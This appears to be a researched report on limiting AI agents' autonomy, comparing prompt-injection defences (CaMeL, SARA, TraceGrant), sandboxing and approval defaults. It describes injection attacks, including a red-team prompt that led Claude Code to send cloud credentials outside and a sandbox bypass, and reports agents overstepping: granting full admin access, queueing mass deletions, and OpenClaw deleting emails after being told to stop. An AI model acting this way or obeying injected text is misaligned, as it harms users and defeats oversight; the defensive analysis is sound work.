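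CaMeL's developers reported that it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 84% to 77%. Later tests by other researchers found larger losses. In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL reduced the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed from 85.3% to 75.3%. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, the loss was 16 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 32 with GPT-4o-mini. The original seven-point loss is therefore close to the best case, and a developer would need to measure the loss again for each model.

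Plans also become much harder to write when the agent operates a computer through its screen, as Operator did. A shopping site might show a pop-up, a login page or a notice that the eggs have sold out, and a plan written in advance has to cover each possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches (points where the next step depends on what has happened), compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

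### Authorising each action as the work unfolds

Two defences from August 2026 try to keep the protection of a fixed plan while letting the agent use what it learns. Before the agent starts, both record what the user has authorised. They then check each consequential action against that record and, unlike Claude Code's automatic reviewer, trace where important details came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The request doesn't include the file's name, so the agent has to search for it. The search result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to someone else. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* introduces a defence called SARA, which accepts the file name because it fills a gap in the user's task. SARA should reject the extra recipient, because that recipient appears only in the search result.

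SARA uses a language model to make these judgements. Its developers compared it with nine other defences, including the tool filter and CaMeL, on 92 AgentDojo tasks with 3,528 attack cases. They also used AgentDyn, a newer test with 141 tasks and 5,202 attack cases involving shopping, everyday errands and GitHub. According to *StepGuard* (2026), which also uses AgentDyn, the test includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores everything it reads will fail some tasks.

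The table gives the three measures for both models, in percent.

| Test and defence | GPT-4o-mini: completed, no attack | GPT-4o-mini: completed under attack | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: completed, no attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: completed under attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 72.5 | 56.0 | 15.8 | 87.7 | 57.4 | 33.3 |
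| AgentDojo, tool filter | 66.7 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 1.6 |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 40.9 | 46.3 | 0.1 | 71.7 | 77.9 | 0.3 |
| AgentDojo, SARA | 66.7 | 63.4 | 0.1 | 81.2 | 77.3 | 0.6 |
| AgentDyn, none | 65.0 | 54.6 | 16.1 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 30.9 |
| AgentDyn, tool filter | 44.2 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| AgentDyn, CaMeL | 25.3 | 31.2 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 0.2 |
| AgentDyn, SARA | 56.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 0.6 |

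All three defences lost more ordinary tasks on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, because more of the work in AgentDyn depends on what the agent finds while working. With Gemini, CaMeL's loss grew from 16 percentage points on AgentDojo to 30 on AgentDyn, and SARA's grew from 7 to 12. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks than SARA with Gemini. On AgentDojo it let through about 10 of 3,528 attacks, compared with about 22 for SARA, but it completed 9 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.

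Much of SARA's usefulness comes from letting the agent fill in details with information it finds while working. Without SARA's record of earlier successful actions, GPT-4o-mini completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks under attack instead of 63%, and the attack success rate barely changed. SARA also needs more computing, and roughly doubled the amount of text the models read on attack cases with GPT-4o-mini.

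Liao and colleagues' defence, TraceGrant, relies more on ordinary software. A language model turns the user's request into a "contract" that lists the permitted actions, required steps, acceptable sources for details such as a payee or an amount, and conditions for completion. Software then blocks any action that doesn't fit the contract. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the contract can let the bill supply the amount but not authorise a second payment.

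Liao and colleagues tested several defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 949 attack cases, running each case three times. FIDES, one of the defences in the table, labels information by how trustworthy and confidential it is. The written plan is an instruction to the agent that no software enforces.

| Defence | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Attacks succeeded |
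|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 73.1% | 9.6% |
| Written plan, not enforced | 84.0% | 74.5% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 75.3% | 76.4% | 1.5% |
| FIDES | 56.9% | 53.3% | 0.4% |
| TraceGrant | 80.7% | 77.3% | 0.0% |

FIDES stopped more attacks than CaMeL but completed 18 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. CaMeL appears to do slightly better when attacked than when not, probably because the mix of tasks differs between the two columns. Office tasks make up 41% of the ordinary tasks but 59% of the attack cases, because each is paired with more attackers' goals than other tasks are.

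The written plan prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and lost little more than one task in 100. TraceGrant prevented the rest but lost about three more tasks in 100. Suppose each completed task is worth $2 to the user and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, a user who chose TraceGrant over the written plan would lose about 33 more tasks, worth about $65, and avoid a 3.3% chance of a successful attack. This is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than about $2,000. It could easily cost more than that if the agent has access to a savings account, but probably wouldn't if the agent has a $100 card limit and no private data.

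TraceGrant's perfect score applies only to a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers designed attacks with full knowledge of the defence, two of 100 succeeded. In one, the bill the user had asked the agent to pay contained false payment details. TraceGrant could confirm that the details came from the right file, but not that they were genuine.

TraceGrant also stopped every attack when used with three other models, which completed between 70% and 76% of ordinary tasks. Liao and colleagues give no results for those models without the defence, so we don't know how many ordinary tasks they failed because of it. With DeepSeek, TraceGrant increased the average time per task from 23 to 30 seconds and the amount of text processed by 37%.

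The results don't show whether TraceGrant is better than SARA, because the two were tested with different models, attacks and numbers of tasks. On AgentDojo, each defence lost fewer ordinary tasks than CaMeL did in the same paper's tests. But each was tested by its own developers, and an independent test might find a smaller advantage.

### Working inside a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and websites an agent's commands can reach, and the agent can work freely inside those limits. The sandbox doesn't need to judge what the user authorised. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could use open network access to send private files to a stranger, or use access to system files to remove the network limit.

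Sandboxing can make an agent more convenient as well as safer, because harmless commands no longer need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions behind the figure, or say how many tasks failed or took longer because of the sandbox.

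A programmer might ask a sandboxed agent to add a feature that needs a software package from an unapproved website. The sandbox blocks the download, so the agent has to ask for access or find another way. Anthropic has described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because people have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

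Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this upkeep in more detail. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic kept the code that Cowork runs inside the virtual machine but moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of it, so that Cowork could still respond and help fix the problem.

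Anthropic also moved some connectors, the programs that link Cowork to other software, out of the virtual machine because updates to it could break them and some had to reach a database or another program on the user's computer. Companies' security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

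Approving a website can let an agent do more than intended. Cowork must connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic had approved them. An outside security report then showed that a hijacked agent could use the same connection to upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by checking both where each request is going and whether it belongs to the current session.

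Finer limits can preserve more of the agent's usefulness. Cowork can open a folder with permission to read files only, to change them, or to change but not delete them. The last setting suits someone who wants an agent to sort and rename family photos, though the agent couldn't remove duplicates.

A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its file-editing tools or connectors, which run directly on the user's computer. Users can put the whole program in a container or virtual machine instead, but an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read.

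### What the tests leave out

The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results come from simulations without real users. TraceGrant can hold a suspicious action until the user approves it, but no user was there to approve actions in these tests, so the held actions never ran. Any task that depended on one counted as a failure. Asking a real user would have interrupted them, but they might have approved the action and let the agent finish the task. They might also have approved an attack by mistake.

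No real money was at stake either. The tests give equal weight to every failed task, whether it was summarising a calendar or paying the rent, and to every successful attack, whether it sends a stray message or empties a bank account. The tests also can't measure how often agents meet attacks in ordinary use, so the one in 1,000 above is only an illustration.

The tasks are also short. The longest in the original AgentDojo required 18 tool calls, while an agent like Muse can keep working after its user closes the app. When a task ends, SARA clears its record of what the user authorised, and Liao and colleagues leave long-running or multi-session tasks to future work. On such tasks, an early restriction might block many later steps, or the agent might have more time to find a way to continue.

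The studies measure the extra computing but not the work of setting up the defences. For TraceGrant, someone has to connect each tool to the system and identify which of the tool's inputs determine where money or information goes. In the second of the two successful attacks on TraceGrant, the contract had a rule for the amount of a rent payment but none for the recipient, which was an optional field in the payment tool. A developer who connects an agent to a new bank would have to find every such field, and check again whenever the bank changed its software.

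## How do developers decide where to set the limits?

A developer who connects an agent to a bank account can block every payment, have the agent ask the user about each one, or let some through. Companies seldom publish a formula for choosing, but they mention many of the same considerations in their documents.

### What developers consider

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows whenever an agent gains new access. Anthropic therefore tries to limit the worst possible damage, which it calls the "blast radius". In April 2026, it decided that the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview was too large for release.

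The size of a loss depends partly on whether the user can undo the action. *Use Grok Bot* explains the limits on a personal agent from xAI, which develops the Grok models. Most of the bot's actions run without approval, but an automatic reviewer holds some back until the user approves them. The approval card may include the warning "This can't be undone". xAI recommends explicit boundaries for messages, purchases, transfers and deletions. It also recommends one for accepting legal terms, which could bind the user long after the task is over.

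Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions doesn't help a customer who finds out on the third day. PPC Land reports that Muse keeps a log of its past and planned actions, but the log helps only users who read it.

A mistake is more serious when it affects other people's property. Anthropic describes a long session in which an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Claude Code's automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

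In another case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer caught this because the request was clear and the role went far beyond it. xAI counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an email or a web page can't authorise anything.

Even a clear request from the user can be dangerous. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The set-up steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have prevented this, because the instruction did come from the user.

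Anthropic also takes the user's skill into account. Most Claude Code users are programmers who can read a shell command, so Anthropic at first relied on them to approve commands. Cowork serves office workers, who may not know that a command beginning with "find" can delete files. Their approval would offer little protection, so Anthropic set a fixed limit instead, and the code Cowork runs can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

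Some powers are much more dangerous together than separately. Meta's guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, covers three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. An agent may have any two of them without supervision. If it needs all three in one session, a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. The rule is easy to apply, but it addresses prompt injection and not the agent's own mistakes, so an agent with only two of the powers could still delete the wrong photos.

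### Four everyday actions

Reading a calendar changes nothing, and a user who connects one has clearly agreed to it. The main danger is that private appointments leak, but a leak requires a second step, such as sending a message or making a web request. Strangers can also send invitations that contain hidden instructions. An agent can therefore read the calendar without asking, as long as software stops it from sending anything out without approval.

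An email is hard to recall, and the sender may not learn of a mistake until the recipient replies. The possible harm has no fixed limit, because one attachment can contain other people's medical or financial details. The agent should draft emails freely but wait for approval before sending them. Most users can judge an email without technical skill, so approval should work better for emails than for shell commands. Users could exempt a narrow class of messages, such as reminders to themselves.

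When an agent makes a $20 purchase with a capped card, the user's maximum loss is known. Suppose that 3% of orders are wrong, as in the earlier spending example, and that the user values the time it takes to answer a question at 50 cents. If the user loses the full price of a wrong order, the expected loss is 60 cents, so asking is slightly better than not asking if the user catches every mistake. If returning the item costs only $5, the expected loss falls to 15 cents, and the agent should buy without asking. The agent still needs a monthly cap, because 100 unwanted orders would cost $2,000. An alert after each purchase would help the user notice mistakes before the return period ends.

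Users often can't recover a bank transfer sent to the wrong person. For a $1,500 transfer, the same 3% error rate means an expected loss of $45. Spending 50 cents to ask an attentive user is worthwhile unless the error rate is below one in 3,000. But a user who caught only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would still lose about $39 per transfer on average. That is probably more than the effort saved by using the agent is worth, so user approval alone isn't enough protection. A safer agent could pay only recipients the user had added through the bank's own app, up to a set amount, and ask for confirmation each time. The user would have to pay anyone new without the agent's help.

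### Five levels of autonomy

Limits like these leave the user with different amounts of work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to a grocery order.

| Level | User's role | How the order might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user shops and calls on the agent for help, such as comparing prices |
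| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the work, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and shops, and asks the user about preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, such as for a login or payment approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent shops and pays alone, and the user can only read a log or switch it off |

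The essay separates an agent's autonomy from its power. An agent whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised, but it can do little damage. Knowing an agent's autonomy level therefore isn't enough to judge how dangerous it is.

One agent can also operate at several levels. Muse browses without asking but needs approval to buy. Claude Code's auto mode is even harder to classify, because a second model handles most approvals while the user can still interrupt and redirect the work.

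Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that moving from level 4 to level 5, which removes the user's approval, sometimes adds little risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as riskier if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue. A level 4 agent might fail such a test only because it stops for approval. If a simple approval lets it continue, it is about as risky as the level 5 agent that passed. Anthropic's tester study supports this argument, since people who approve 86% of dangerous commands remove little of the danger. The argument is much weaker when the approver reads each request carefully.

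The essay concedes that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. It says such agents might be useful in closed environments, or where the material is so complex that human involvement would worsen the result.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent stays within that level. The body would then run its own tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate could become invalid and need renewal.

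In one proposed test, the agent first works without any help and counts as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it doesn't, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. This shows how much help an agent needs, but not why. One agent might stop because an enforced limit requires approval, and another because it can't do the next step. Both would get the same rating, although a better model could move the second agent up a level.

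Certificates would also need frequent renewal because developers change the models their agents run on. OpenAI replaced Operator's model about four months after releasing the agent. If users can change an agent's permissions, as they can with Muse, the certificate would have to cover the least strict setting.

### How the defaults compare

Without such certificates, each company decides for itself what its agents do by default.

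| Agent | Runs without asking | Needs approval | Refused or blocked | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Browsing, filling a cart | Purchases, emails and other final steps with outside effects | Banking transactions, certain websites | Could take over the browser |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Browsing, running code | High-impact actions, such as purchases | Bank transfers and other disallowed tasks | Could choose which apps to connect and take over the browser |
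| Dots (September 2026) | Read-only research in connected apps | Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet | Actions that fail a separate check | Custom Rules for what a Dot may do alone |
| Muse (September 2026) | Browsing, low-risk tasks already authorised | Purchases, emails and other actions that are hard to undo | Anything Sentinel rejects | Permissions for each service, task, purchase or period |
| Claude Code (August 2026) | Reading files, most edits in the project, actions the reviewer allows | Any action, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Sending secrets outside, and other actions the reviewer rejects | Narrow permissions, extra bans, or a different mode |

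ChatGPT agent kept several of Operator's safeguards, including watch mode on certain sites, according to help pages from OpenAI.

Dots can start work that nobody has requested. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a Dot looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with tools that can't change anything. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. A separate check takes place before a Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

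Axios reports that Muse's users can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time.

The default in Claude Code has changed the most. Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks of the launch. It responded with the sandbox, and later made the automatic reviewer the default. But in August, Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

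PPC Land reports that Meta's designers also expected a prompt at every step to train people to approve everything, so Muse stops only for actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar rule for agents that companies build for their employees. Actions that change something need approval by default, though the agent's author can relax this requirement.

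Agents can therefore read, browse and edit code more freely than before, but purchases in Dots and Muse still need approval, as they did in Operator. ChatGPT Wallet enforces that approval, while Operator relied on its model to request it. Coding agents probably gained freedom sooner because programmers can inspect and undo most edits, whereas a shopper can return a wrong order only if the shop accepts it.

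### Blocks by shops, airlines and banks

Even if the user and the developer both allow a purchase, the seller or the bank may refuse it. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and the brokerage Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan were also blocking them. According to Axios, the restaurant booking service Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Those users could lose their accounts regardless of what the agent's developer promised.

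Shops struggle to tell a customer's agent from an attacker. PPC Land quotes Brent Peterson, who writes about AI shopping, as saying an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser.

Sellers also have a commercial reason to prefer human visitors. Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore, and an airline can offer a traveller a better seat during booking. Banks probably block purchases by agents partly because it is unsettled who pays for an agent's mistake, and a blocked purchase can't lead to a dispute. A brokerage has even more at stake, because a hijacked agent could sell a customer's investments.

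These blocks make agents less useful even when they would have made no mistakes. If four in five businesses accepted agents, an agent trying to book a flight, a hotel and a restaurant could book all three only about half the time. OpenAI warns that some sites block agents by accident and that fraud systems may cancel legitimate purchases. It has published guidance for businesses and is working with four fraud-prevention companies on the problem.

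Blocking may also give developers a reason to disguise their agents, because a site can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself but may let through one that imitates a person. PPC Land describes one of Muse's three checkout methods as simulating a person filling in a form. The other two exchange data directly with Shopify's or Stripe's systems, which makes it easier for sellers to recognise an agent and set conditions. Shopify, for example, requires agents that buy for customers to include human review. Few sites were ready for agents to buy through direct data exchange in May 2026, when a scan of more than three million found only 26 that had published files for the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for such purchases.

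### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Some researchers want to rule out fully autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and recognised the error. An autonomous system with the authority to respond might have started a war.

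Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of autonomy that models can handle more freedom than people give them. Part of its evidence was an estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. But how much freedom a model can handle depends on the success rate the task requires. Failing half the time may be acceptable for draft code, which a programmer can throw away, but not for a rent payment. Anthropic also earns more when customers who pay by usage leave their agents running longer.

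The paper's case against laws that would require approval of every action is stronger, because its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. But the false alarm in 1980 called for a different kind of judgement, because it was a rare event with enormous stakes and the people on duty had other systems to consult. Someone who approves one $1,500 transfer a month is closer to their position than a programmer looking at the hundredth prompt of the day. Approval fatigue is a good reason to ask about fewer actions, as long as the agent still asks about the few severe ones.

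None of the agents in the defaults table is fully autonomous as Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it, since their users can still approve, redirect or restrict some of the work. The current dispute is mostly about how close to full autonomy developers should go. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It argues that this access is justified as long as other limits cap the damage, because its developers get more done and the disadvantage of not using agents keeps growing. A possible weakness in this reasoning, based on Mitchell and colleagues' argument, is that each extension of access can seem reasonable by itself, while together they leave people with much less control.

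### Commercial pressure and public failures

Customers may abandon an agent that stops too often. Futurism quotes an early Operator user who found it "simply too slow". The user also complained that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed it, so fewer questions alone would not have solved the problem. Strict permission prompts can also drive people to remove their protection. Anthropic reports that before the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

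Fees on purchases could add to the pressure. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now. Meta told Axios that it was exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse. If either company earned a fee on each purchase, it would lose that fee whenever a user changed their mind at the approval screen.

A public failure pushes developers toward tighter limits. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw, used by Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, started deleting her emails in bulk and carried on after she told it to stop. Lambert (2026) writes in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that events like this scare people away from agents. He still let an assistant he had built change his notes and spending log, but he put the controls in the software around the model.

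A developer deciding whether to remove a prompt has to weigh a small gain for many people against a large loss for a few. Suppose that removing one prompt a week saves each of 10 million users ten seconds. Together they save about 28,000 hours a week, worth roughly $560,000 at $20 an hour. If the change also causes ten serious mistakes a week, it benefits users overall only if those mistakes cost less than about $56,000 each on average. Wrong grocery orders would cost far less, but a deleted company database could cost more. The company may have reason to keep the prompt even when removing it would benefit users overall, because a single deleted inbox can make the news and the time saved probably won't.
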